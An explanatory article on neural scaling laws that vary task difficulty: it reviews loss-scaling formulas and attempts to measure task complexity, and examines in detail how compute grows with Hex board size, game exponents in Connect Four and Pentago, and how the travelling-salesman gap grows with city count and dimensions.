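# Scaling laws for task and environment complexity

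## Scaling laws and the idea of measuring task difficulty

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers use these laws to estimate how a large model will perform from small ones they can train cheaply. Most of these laws keep the task fixed, as predicting text, and vary only the resources. A smaller body of research varies the task instead, to test whether performance, or the resources needed to reach it, follows an equally regular curve as a game board gets bigger, a puzzle takes more steps or a piece of work takes a person longer. This section covers the ordinary laws first because the research on task difficulty uses their terms.

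### Loss, size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They measured the loss, a penalty that rises as the model gives a lower probability to the token (word or word fragment) that actually comes next. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N as

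L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.38. Each doubling of size multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The formulas for the amount of data and for compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) have the same shape, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

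All three are power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^b, which become straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b sets the slope of the line, and the coefficient a shifts it up or down. In the formula above, b is −0.076 and a is about 11.5. An improvement in training that lowers only the coefficient cuts the loss by the same percentage at every size, whereas one that makes the exponent steeper cuts it by a larger percentage as size increases. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no fundamental meaning, so the exponent is more likely to be general.

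Later fits usually add a floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the best-known formula of this type, which Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla. With D for the number of training tokens, they got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, this gives a loss just under 2. Further scaling cannot reduce the loss below 1.82.

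A test score cannot follow a rising power law forever, because it stops at 100%. Scores tend to trace a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between a floor and a ceiling. The usual example is the logistic curve, which psychologists use to describe how people do on test items. It puts the chance that someone of ability θ answers correctly at

p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where d is the difficulty of the item, k the steepness of the curve and g the chance of guessing right.

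The two shapes can describe the same progress. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suppose that the loss above the floor falls with compute C as A·C^(−α), and that an answer counts only if all T of its tokens come out right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is

p = e^(−T·A·C^(−α))

A task score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so it can seem to jump while the underlying loss declines at its usual rate.

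### Four questions about harder tasks

T in the last formula is a property of the task, not the model. When tasks vary, one might ask four different questions, and people discussing "scaling with complexity" often conflate them.

1. How does a fixed model do as tasks get harder? This needs no new training, only a graded set of tasks.
2. How much more compute or data does it take to hold performance constant as tasks get harder? This needs a fresh series of trained systems at each level of difficulty, which is what Andy Jones produced in 2021 for the board game Hex.
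3. How does performance grow with the time an agent spends in an environment during one run? An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees their results; the environment is whatever it acts on, including the rules, the tools and the scoring.
4. How does performance grow with the number of environments an agent has met in training? Here the interesting scores come from environments that are new to it.

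Fogelson and colleagues' formula can give very different answers to questions 1 and 2. For a fixed model, success falls exponentially with the length of the answer, T. The compute needed to keep success constant grows only as a power law, C ∝ T^(1/α). They estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute under Chinchilla's exponents, so doubling the length of the answer at constant success would also take about 90 times as much. The calculation assumes that the system never notices and repairs its own mistakes, but real agents sometimes do.

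In question 4, "more training data" can mean more attempts at one task, more tasks in one environment, or more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a new task, which changes what the agent has to achieve, from a new environment, which changes how the world responds to the agent. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fitted exponent was largest for environments, smaller for tasks and smallest for recorded attempts, in all 18 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain. With few environments, extra tasks brought almost no gain. A single curve fitted to the total amount of data would not have shown these differences.

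### What makes one task harder than another

Answering any of the four questions requires a complexity variable, a measured property of the task or environment that an experimenter can increase. Candidates include the size of the solution space, the number of steps, the required precision of the result, the number of tools an agent has to handle, and the working time a skilled person needs. This working time is the basis of the "time horizons" often quoted for AI agents.

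The oldest idea is to measure a task's difficulty by its size. *Proposal*, a 2021 forum post by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. DeepMind had just trained agents in XLand, a simulated world with automatically generated maps and games, and readers were comparing the result to GPT-3. The post argued that this comparison left out the complexity of the problem. Language models train on the same sort of text that people later use them for, but XLand is far simpler than any real workplace, so forecasts also need to account for how the required compute grows with complexity.

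Meulemans and colleagues proposed varying four things: the states the world can be in, the games, the available actions, and the other players. Counting the possible policies, or complete rules for which action to take in each situation, suggests why this might matter a great deal. An agent that stores one action for every combination of state and game has |A|^(|S|·|G|) possible policies, where |A|, |S| and |G| are the numbers of actions, states and games. With four actions and one game, ten states allow about a million policies and twenty states about a trillion. They thought this count severely overestimates the real difficulty, because neural networks exploit similarities between states. They also doubted whether clean laws existed, whether the separate dimensions would combine into one formula, and whether real work resembles a more complicated XLand.

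Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, had already pointed out a deeper problem with using size to measure difficulty. Suppose an environment emits an endless stream of random symbols and rewards the agent for repeating each one. Any full description of that environment is enormous, and so is the list of correct actions, but the winning policy is trivial because the agent only has to copy each symbol. He therefore measured an environment's difficulty by the policy it requires. In the simplest form of this measure, difficulty is the length of the shortest program that achieves the best possible reward in the environment.

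Hernández-Orallo immediately saw that this was too strict. In his example, the best policy has complexity 30, but one of complexity 14 does almost as well, and most people would call such an environment fairly easy. His follow-up, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), therefore uses the shortest acceptable policy, with a variant that also counts the resources the policy consumes. This seems to be the most principled definition available, but it is nearly useless for measuring difficulty outside toy worlds, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. The 2013 experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

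The number of steps is far easier to count, but it misleads in other ways. If an exercise combines ten simple additions and is marked right only when all ten are right, someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time passes about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation and regard it as a common trick for making benchmarks look harder. Extra length can also make success more likely. One commenter on Meulemans and colleagues' post observed that a chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game they would have won with more time, since a longer game leaves room to recover from errors.

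Human working time can be measured for almost anything people do, but many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, as Hernández-Orallo noted. For agents that use software, designers tend to count structural features of the task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists rounds of tool calls, chains of dependent subtasks, access permissions and irreversible actions among the measures in use. A model's own failure rate would be a simpler measure, but *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) objects that it reflects the weaknesses of one model, which depend on its training data. Using it would also make any scaling law partly circular.

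Attempts to find a universal unit of task difficulty have gone badly so far. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained a standard agent on many variants of four simple games and tried to predict its losses from three theoretical measures of hardness, such as the number of moves between the most distant states. A single formula for all four games explained 9% of the variation, while separate formulas for each game explained 96%, 92%, 67% and 42%. Separate formulas were bound to fit somewhat better because they have more free parameters, but the gap is wide. Difficulty also depended on the format of the input. Small grid puzzles were harder for the agent when it saw them as images, while versions of the arcade games Freeway and Breakout were harder when it received the same information as a list of numbers.

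In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested two general measures of task complexity. Both measures run random, untrained policies and estimate how strongly the policy's settings affect the reward. One rated a robot arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other rated tasks that reward only success as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer. Both results contradict what is known from robotics and ordinary experience with training.

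Zhou and colleagues scored more than 16,000 test questions on 18 separate scales instead of using a single unit of difficulty. The scales include logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge and volume. This seems the right way to describe tasks in general, but for a scaling law the remaining, more modest option is to vary one thing within one family of tasks.

### Four tests for a law

Even within one family, a smooth curve through some points is weak evidence, and there are four things to check.

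The experimenter should change only the variable being studied. Nkhumise and colleagues compared a two-joint arm, with segments of 0.95 and 0.70 metres, with a one-joint arm of 1.65 metres, so that both had the same reach and only the number of joints differed. Task length is harder to isolate. Playing noughts and crosses a thousand times in a row before receiving the total score is a very long task, but, as the comment under the 2021 post argued, it is probably not much harder than playing once. Length also adds little difficulty to many arcade games, because the situation keeps resetting.

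A second check is whether the fit predicts cases it was not fitted to, preferably harder ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) treat such prediction as the main purpose of a scaling law in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, and they give an example of a fit that passes this check, although they varied compute and not the task. They trained agents in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and rated them by Elo, the chess rating system, counting a "win" whenever one agent outscored another on the same level. A line fitted to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations predicted the results at 10^18 to within about 6 percentage points of win rate, and at 10^19 to within about 11. Fits to the raw game score extrapolated much worse, so whether a scaling law appears at all can depend on the choice of metric.

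Small errors in a fit also grow as the fit is extrapolated further. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding one published Chinchilla exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Different curves can fit the same data well but imply different results beyond it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the observed training range well, but only the sigmoid has a ceiling. Sometimes more data shows which curve is right. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 hours of processor time predicted an eventual score of 1.0, while one fitted from 5,000 hours upwards predicted 0.74. The actual score levelled off near 0.65, in line with the sigmoid's prediction. Studies of task difficulty are more prone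 to this problem than studies of compute because they often have only a few difficulty levels.

The last check is whether the result carries over to another domain, and it may in part. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, although the coefficients differed tenfold. The exponents for the best batch size, the amount of experience behind each update, differed more, at 0.39 and 0.26. In Craftax, a smaller model also overtook a larger one for a while as compute increased, probably because the agent was dropping its fighting skill to learn to find its way into a dungeon. They concluded that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. Results from language models also give reason for caution. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to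 predict task scores from training loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

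## Board size in Hex and the compute needed to play it well

Hex is a game for two players on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides and tries to join them with an unbroken chain of stones, placing one stone per turn on any empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible. Board size is an unusually clean way to vary the game's complexity, because the rules are the same at every size. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied board size, model size and length of training to estimate how much more compute each extra row and column requires.

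### Self-play and ratings

Jones trained the players with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game only by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move. A tree search uses both outputs to explore likely continuations, here 64 positions per move, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger.

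To compare players, Jones used Elo ratings. If player i has rating r_i and player j has r_j, the expected score of i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted win rate, so the scale needs a fixed point. Jones chose MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero. Weaker players have negative ratings, and a rating of −400 means about one win in eleven games against a perfect opponent on any of these boards. Without such an anchor, comparing a 4×4 player with a 9×9 player would make little sense.

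The experiment covered boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and about 200 models, the smallest with a single neuron and the largest with eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and had every pair on the same board size play 1,024 games, for a total of roughly 700 million. Training took about 500 hours of processor time on gaming graphics cards. The best players matched MoHex over 128 games.

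### The compute frontier

A single training run traces a rough sigmoid, starting at random play and levelling off at whatever that network can manage. Jones was more interested in the compute frontier, the highest rating that any snapshot reached for a given amount of training compute. On every board the frontier is flat at first, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. One formula with five parameters describes all seven frontiers. With b for the length of the board's side and C for the number of training operations, it has two parts:

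plateau = 570 − 270·b

incline = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·b − 4400

The predicted rating equals the incline, except that it cannot drop below the plateau or rise above zero.

Perfect play begins where the incline reaches zero, at log₁₀(C) = (4400 + 430·b)/510. Adding one to b therefore adds 430/510, or about 0.84, to log₁₀(C). The study's main result is that each step in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7 (10^0.84). The rounded parameters give the following values.

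| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at first improvement | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

The compute needed to play Hex well grows exponentially with the side length of the board, which is much faster than a power law. With training compute held fixed, playing strength relative to perfect play falls by 430 Elo points each time the side grows by one cell. For example, if an amount of compute is just enough to train a perfect player on a 7×7 board, the same amount on an 8×8 board trains a player that beats a perfect opponent in about one game out of 13.

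The slope is 510 points per order of magnitude on every board, so a larger board shifts the curve sideways without flattening it. But Jones built this common slope into the formula, so the fit shows only that the data are compatible with one slope.

### Two figures that do not follow from the parameters

The text of the paper also states that compute at takeoff, the point where training first produces an improvement over random play, grows by a factor of 4 per step in board size, and that the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 Elo per step. Neither number follows from the fitted parameters. In the fit, takeoff is where the incline meets the plateau, at log₁₀(C) = (4970 + 160·b)/510, so compute at takeoff grows by a factor of about 2.1 per step. The slope of the fitted plateau implies that the gap widens by 270 Elo per step.

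Rounding is far too small to explain this, and the figures in the text are also inconsistent with each other. If the incline rises by 500 Elo per order of magnitude, and each step moves its top end out 7-fold and its bottom end 4-fold, the gap can widen by only about 120 points per step. The plots in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* fit the parameters better. Their rating scale runs down to about −2,000, low enough to include a random 9×9 player at −1,860, whereas 500 points per step would put random play 3,000 points lower on 9×9 than on 3×3.

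The latest version, dated 15 April 2021, still contains the discrepancy. A 2025 survey of the field, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, repeats the 4-fold figure without comment.

The 7-fold result still holds because it depends only on the incline, but it is less exact than it looks. A second fit in Jones's appendix has slopes of 600 for compute and −590 for board size, which imply that each step up in board size takes nearly 10 times as much compute.

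### Predicting larger boards

Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the frontiers of larger ones. The error, the share of variation left unexplained, was small even with few boards and fell roughly exponentially, from about 0.3 to 0.003, as more boards were included in the fit. Few studies of task difficulty pass this kind of test, and it is the best reason to take the Hex result seriously. The test was slightly easier than a true forecast, because Jones tried several formulas before choosing this one, apparently after seeing the results for all seven boards.

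Hex players traditionally use an 11×11 board, two sizes larger than any in the data. The formula gives log₁₀(C) = (4400 + 430·11)/510 = 17.9, or 8 × 10^17 operations, about 49 times as many as for 9×9. Jones's fastest-trained 9×9 player took just under three hours on one graphics card to come within 50 points of perfect play, so an 11×11 player might take about six days if training ran equally efficiently on the larger board.

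Rounding in the published parameters alone makes the absolute figure uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Under the appendix fit, going from 9×9 to 11×11 would take 93 times as much compute instead of 49 times.

The shape of the curve matters more. If the required compute were a power of the side length and matched the fitted values at 3×3 and 9×9, an 11×11 board would need only 8 times as much compute as a 9×9 board. If compute instead grew exponentially with the number of cells and matched the same two values, the 11×11 board would need about 650 times as much. Both alternatives differ from the fitted line by more than a factor of four at 6×6, so the middle boards are evidence against them, but data from seven sizes would not rule out a curve that bends less.

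The best training method might also change with board size. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) reports a similar change in Hex, although for search without AlphaZero's training. On 5×5 boards, the paper's new search method, which shares its title, lost slightly more often than it won against an established method called GRAVE at all four time limits. On 11×11 boards it won between 68% and 76% of games, so choosing between the two methods by their 5×5 results would have meant choosing the weaker one for 11×11.

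MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9, so on 11×11 nobody could use it to check whether a player had reached zero Elo, the rating of perfect play. A very strong program is a poor substitute if the players under test never beat it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a neural network with tree search scored 0% on 13×13 against the engine KataHex, whether it ran 100 simulations per move or 1,600. The same player beat a version of itself without search in 91% to 99% of games, so search had made it much stronger, but this improvement did not show in its score against KataHex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, dealt with a similar problem in Connect Four by weakening a perfect player to various degrees, which gave their agents opponents at every level. For large Hex boards, a set of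 engines weakened to different degrees would probably work better than a single very strong one, though it would still not show how far the players are from perfect play.

### Trading training for search

All the ratings so far come from players that search 64 positions per move. For a selection of 9×9 snapshots, Jones varied this number from 1 to 512. More search raised the rating of a given snapshot along a sigmoid, so a weak network gained only so much from it. Across snapshots, the cheapest combinations of training and search for a given rating fell close to

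log₁₀(test) = 29 − 1.2·log₁₀(train) + 0.004·Elo

where "train" is training compute and "test" is the compute spent on search during play. Ten times more training thus replaces about 15 times as much search, until the search is down to a single position and cannot shrink further. With training held fixed, a gain of 250 Elo costs ten times more search.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than computation during training, and suggested that the two trade so evenly in percentage terms because a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. The exchange rate comes only from 9×9 boards, so whether it changes with board size is an open question. The answer matters for the 7-fold figure, which would be different for players that searched more on larger boards.

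### Other board games

Hex has very simple rules, and Jones wondered whether the smooth curves were peculiar to it. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles and rotate one quarter of the board each turn. Neumann and Gros kept each board at its usual size, so their work tests how quickly playing strength rises with compute, but not how much more compute a larger board requires.

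They first convert the slope to a form that allows comparison. An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of a player's strength γ, and player i's expected score against player j is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute C, then strength follows the power law γ ∝ C^(c/400). For Hex, the exponent is 510/400, or about 1.3.

The exponent was 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, and 0.37 in Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits and capture them. To gain 400 points, a Hex player needs about 6 times as much compute, a Connect Four or Pentago player about 66 times as much, and an Oware player about 500 times as much. The Oware figure is the least reliable because the larger networks trained badly.

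The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are surprisingly close, given how much the games differ. A Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288, while Connect Four games last longer, 25 turns on average against 17. The exponents for network size were also close, at 0.88 and 0.87. The number of available moves therefore does not seem to determine these exponents. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex scales so much more steeply. They mention two possible reasons, the type of game and the choice of network, since Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks and they varied only the width. Because the studies differ in both respects, the gap in exponents cannot be taken as a measure of how Hex differs from Connect Four.

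Jones's comparison of Hex to a random-number contest describes neither Hex nor Connect Four well. Jones observed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and compared this to a contest in which each side draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. That contest has an exponent of exactly 1, which gives a two-thirds win rate to the player with twice the compute. The fitted Hex slope implies 71%, and the Connect Four exponent implies 59%.

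The exponents matter most when extrapolating from one game to another. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size in Connect Four and Pentago grows with compute to the power of about 0.63. If the same scaling law held for Go and chess, DeepMind's original networks would have been up to 100 times too small for their training budgets. The shortfall would be much smaller under Oware's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.49. Neumann and Gros pointed out that Go and chess are far larger games and that DeepMind used another type of network, so both scaling laws may fail to apply.

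### Why power laws appear, and where they fail

The fits so far describe the curves but don't explain them. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for an explanation in how often each board position occurs. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α near 1. The frequencies of positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow the same law, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

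The game's branching is enough to produce this Zipf pattern. If every position allows k moves and players choose at random, a given position d moves into the game turns up about once in k^d games, and there are about k^d positions at that depth. Frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank. Simulations of Connect Four and Pentago with random moves also produced approximate Zipf curves, so the pattern does not come from skilled play.

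To connect frequencies to performance, Neumann and Gros borrowed the quantization model, which was developed for language models. It assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they come up, and that each skill takes a fixed amount of capacity, c. A network with N parameters then masters the N/c most common skills, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^(α−1). Taken literally, this formula cannot work for board games, because with α at or below 1 the predicted loss does not fall. The idea that networks learn common things first might still carry over.

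Two of their experiments support that idea. In Connect Four, the players' estimates of who would win were most accurate for common positions and became worse for rarer ones. The rarer positions tend to come later in the game, when a conventional solver needs far less time to work out the result, so a position's frequency evidently affected accuracy more than its difficulty did.

The other experiment varied how randomly trained Connect Four players chose their moves. Reducing the randomness changed both the distribution of positions and the exponent linking playing strength to network size. The two changed together over a range where the chance of choosing an optimal move stayed constant, which suggests that the distribution itself affects the scaling law. The quantization model predicts a linear relation between them, but the observed relation was not linear. At the lowest randomness settings,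 75% to 90% of the positions came from a few games repeated over and over, so the exponents there are hard to interpret.

Oware and Checkers are exceptions to this pattern. In both games, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players capture pieces until few remain, so the tree of possible positions widens and then narrows, and the same nearly empty boards recur. For instance, two kings can be arranged on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. In Oware, more than 80% of positions outside roughly the 160 most common are end positions. Larger Oware networks judged these end positions better than small networks did, but judged openings worse. The largest network first learned the openings and later lost much of what it had learned about them.

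Neumann and Gros suspect that the problem comes from how training targets change. The right estimate for an opening shifts as the players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game stays the same, so a large network may retain the many end positions and forget the openings. If so, Hex should behave like Connect Four and Pentago, since its players only add stones. But this explanation is incomplete, because removing all late turns from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, perhaps because whole board positions are only a rough stand-in for the skills a network learns.

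## City count and dimensions in the travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip, or tour, that visits every city on a list once. There are (n − 1)!/2 different tours of n cities, because neither the starting city nor the direction of travel changes the length. That makes 12 tours for five cities and about 3 × 10^62 for fifty. No known method always finds the best tour in a time that grows only as a power of n. The problem is NP-hard, which means that such a method could be used to solve a vast class of other problems in a time that also grows only as a power of their size.

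*Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization* (Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott, 2025) uses the travelling salesman problem to separate two kinds of complexity. The solution space is the set of possible answers, and the representation space is the set of possible descriptions of a problem. In most domains the two grow together. A language model with a larger vocabulary has more words to represent and more texts it could write. Adding cities to the travelling salesman problem multiplies the possible tours. Adding spatial dimensions, so that each city has three or ten coordinates instead of two, complicates the description but leaves the number of tours unchanged. Adding cities separates the two less cleanly, because each extra city also adds coordinates to the input.

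### A fixed network and a growing problem

Jones's Hex study measured the compute needed for perfect play. Weissman and colleagues instead fixed the size of the network, trained it for as long as they could, and measured how far from perfect it remained. They trained a new network for each version of the problem, so their results show what a network of a given size can learn, not how one trained network performs as problems get harder. Similar curves exist for conventional software. *On the Empirical Scaling of Running Time for Finding Optimal Solutions* (Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues, 2017) fitted the running time of solvers against the number of cities.

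Each network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It read the coordinates of all the cities and produced a tour one city at a time, choosing only among cities it had not yet visited. The cities lay at random in a square with sides of length 1, or in the equivalent cube or higher-dimensional shape. One set of experiments varied the number of cities from 5 to 50 in steps of five, in two dimensions. The other varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 100, first with 10 cities and then with 20.

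For the first set, Weissman and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the network proposes whole tours and gets a higher reward for shorter ones, so it needs no optimal tours to learn from. In supervised training, it learns to imitate optimal tours city by city. Supervised training therefore required 128 million optimal tours, 12.8 million for each city count, which they computed with an exact solver called Concorde. A 24-core machine took about ten days to solve 1.28 million 50-city problems, so the full 50-city set amounts to roughly 100 machine-days.

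The version of Concorde they used accepts only two-dimensional problems, so in higher dimensions they trained by reinforcement learning alone and used the best tour from 100 or 1,000 runs of a simple search in place of the optimal one. In two dimensions, where they could check, the average length of these substitute tours was statistically indistinguishable from that of the optimal tours.

The measure of performance is the suboptimality gap, the average length of the network's tours minus the average length of the optimal ones. For 20 cities, the researchers trained networks of 12 sizes, from about 60,000 to 6 million parameters. The gap fell as a power law of network size, except among the larger networks, which had not finished training and were left out of the fit. Doubling the network's size reduced the gap by 33% under reinforcement learning and 39% under supervised training. These reductions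 may be specific to the set-up. In *LRM-1B* (2025), a study of large networks for routing problems, doubling the size reduced the gap by only about 5% on average, and the strength of the relation depended on how complex the test problems were.

### More cities

With the network's size fixed, the gap grew with the number of cities n as

gap = ((n − 4.99)/191)^1.86 under reinforcement learning

gap = ((n − 4.99)/224)^1.69 under supervised training

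The first formula gives these values:

| Cities | Possible tours | Gap | Gap as a share of the optimal tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 4 × 10^30 | 0.023 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 1 × 10^46 | 0.043 | 0.8% |

These specialised networks are very good at small problems, whereas the general-purpose language models tested in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) began to struggle at about ten cities. The specialised networks' gap grows far more slowly than the number of possible tours. Going from 20 to 40 cities multiplies the number of tours by more than 10^29 but the gap by less than five.

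Weissman and colleagues included the offset of 4.99 in both formulas because a problem with no cities is meaningless. The offset is just below the number of cities in the smallest problem they studied, where the networks are almost perfect, and the formulas have no meaning for fewer cities. It also makes the curve steeper than the exponent alone would. Doubling n from 20 to 40 multiplies the gap by 4.8, compared with 3.6 for an exponent of 1.86 without an offset.

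The exponents are imprecise. The reinforcement learning fit uses nine city counts, up to 45, and the supervised fit uses six, up to 30, with one training run at each. When the researchers refitted the formula leaving out one run at a time, the exponent ranged from 1.81 to 2.22 for reinforcement learning and from 1.48 to 1.94 for supervised learning. These ranges overlap, so the data do not show that the gap grows faster under one method than under the other. But every exponent is well above 1, which shows that the gap grows faster than the number of cities under both methods.

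The fits leave out the larger runs because all of them had bigger gaps than the formula predicts. Weissman and colleagues attribute this to unfinished training. The supervised networks were still improving quickly as the training schedule neared its end. The 50-city network trained by reinforcement learning, which ran for 24 days on one graphics card, started poorly and never caught up. This explanation is plausible, and the learning curves support it. Still, Jones's formula predicted results on larger boards from smaller ones. The city law has passed no such test, since the only problems larger than those in the fit missed the curve.

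Supervised networks learn by predicting the next city in an optimal tour. As the number of cities rose, their finished tours got worse but their loss on each prediction fell, so scoring them by that loss would have reversed the finding. Weissman and colleagues suggest that networks might learn more from each example in larger problems, because each correct next city also rules out more wrong ones. The total loss over a whole tour may still rise, since larger tours contain more predictions, but they did not measure it.

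The city law was fitted at only one network size, so it does not directly give the increase in network size needed to handle more cities equally well. If the effect of network size at 20 cities also holds at 40, keeping the gap constant when going from 20 to 40 cities would take roughly 15 times as many parameters under reinforcement learning and roughly 7 or 8 times as many under supervised training.

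### Why the city law must fail

The fitted curve cannot continue forever, and showing this takes only a comparison with tours chosen at random.

1. A random tour of n cities has n legs. Weissman and colleagues give the average distance between two random points in the unit square as 0.521, so the average random tour has length 0.521·n.
2. The optimal tour grows more slowly, because its legs get shorter as the square fills up. The University of Waterloo's *Data for TSP Constant*, based on 10,000 random problems at each of many sizes, puts its length at about 0.712·√n when n is large.
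3. The gap of a random tour is the difference, 0.521·n − 0.712·√n. For large n the second term hardly matters, so this gap grows almost in proportion to n.
4. The fitted gap grows roughly as n^1.86. However small it is at first, it must eventually overtake something that grows as n.

For reinforcement learning, the two curves meet at roughly 40,000 cities:

| Cities | Gap from the fitted law | Gap of a random tour |
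|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 498 |
| 10,000 | 1,570 | 5,140 |
| 40,000 | 20,800 | 20,700 |
| 100,000 | 114,000 | 51,900 |

Beyond that point, the law predicts that a fully trained network would do worse than visiting the cities in random order. This is absurd, but it only becomes impossible at about 130,000 cities, where the predicted tour is longer than 130,000 diagonals of the square, even though no leg can be longer than one diagonal. The supervised fit has a smaller exponent, and its predicted tour reaches the length of a random tour later, at about 220,000 cities.

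The meeting point is uncertain. If the reinforcement-learning curve keeps its value at 40 cities but has an exponent of 1.95, which is within the range found by leaving out one run at a time, it meets the random tour at about 21,000 cities instead of 40,000. In either case the contradiction lies hundreds of times beyond the largest problem in the fit. The data from 5 to 45 cities show no sign of it, so a law can fit well and still be false outside its range. Weissman and colleagues point out that the scaling laws for language models run into similar contradictions at enormous sizes.

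The curve probably bends long before 40,000 cities. At 1,000 cities it already predicts tours nearly twice as long as the optimum of about 23. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports networks whose 1,000-city tours were only 1.3% to 3.5% longer than those of a strong conventional solver. These networks had a different design and were apparently used on a different layout of cities, so the result doesn't test the law directly, but it shows that neural networks in general need not do nearly as badly as the curve predicts.

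Weissman and colleagues expect their law to become too pessimistic for large problems, and suggest that a formula with a bend might describe the gap better. But such a formula needs extra constants, and it is of little use for forecasting unless forecasters can locate the bend without data from beyond it.

### More dimensions

Adding dimensions produced a different curve. The gap rose quickly at first and then levelled off towards a ceiling. With d for the number of dimensions, the fits are

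gap = 0.053 − 0.072/1.18^d for 10 cities

gap = 0.209 − 0.557/1.66^d for 20 cities

Each extra dimension closes 15% of the remaining distance to the ceiling with 10 cities, and 40% with 20 cities. Although the experiments went up to 100 dimensions, the fits use only 2 to 12 dimensions for 10 cities and 2 to 10 for 20 cities. The runs in higher dimensions again had larger gaps than the fitted curve predicts. Above 20 dimensions, the learning curves show that training was incomplete. Between 11 and 15 dimensions, the learning curves resemble those of the runs in the fit, and the researchers excluded these runs because of results at neighbouring sizes. This makes the height of the ceiling uncertain.

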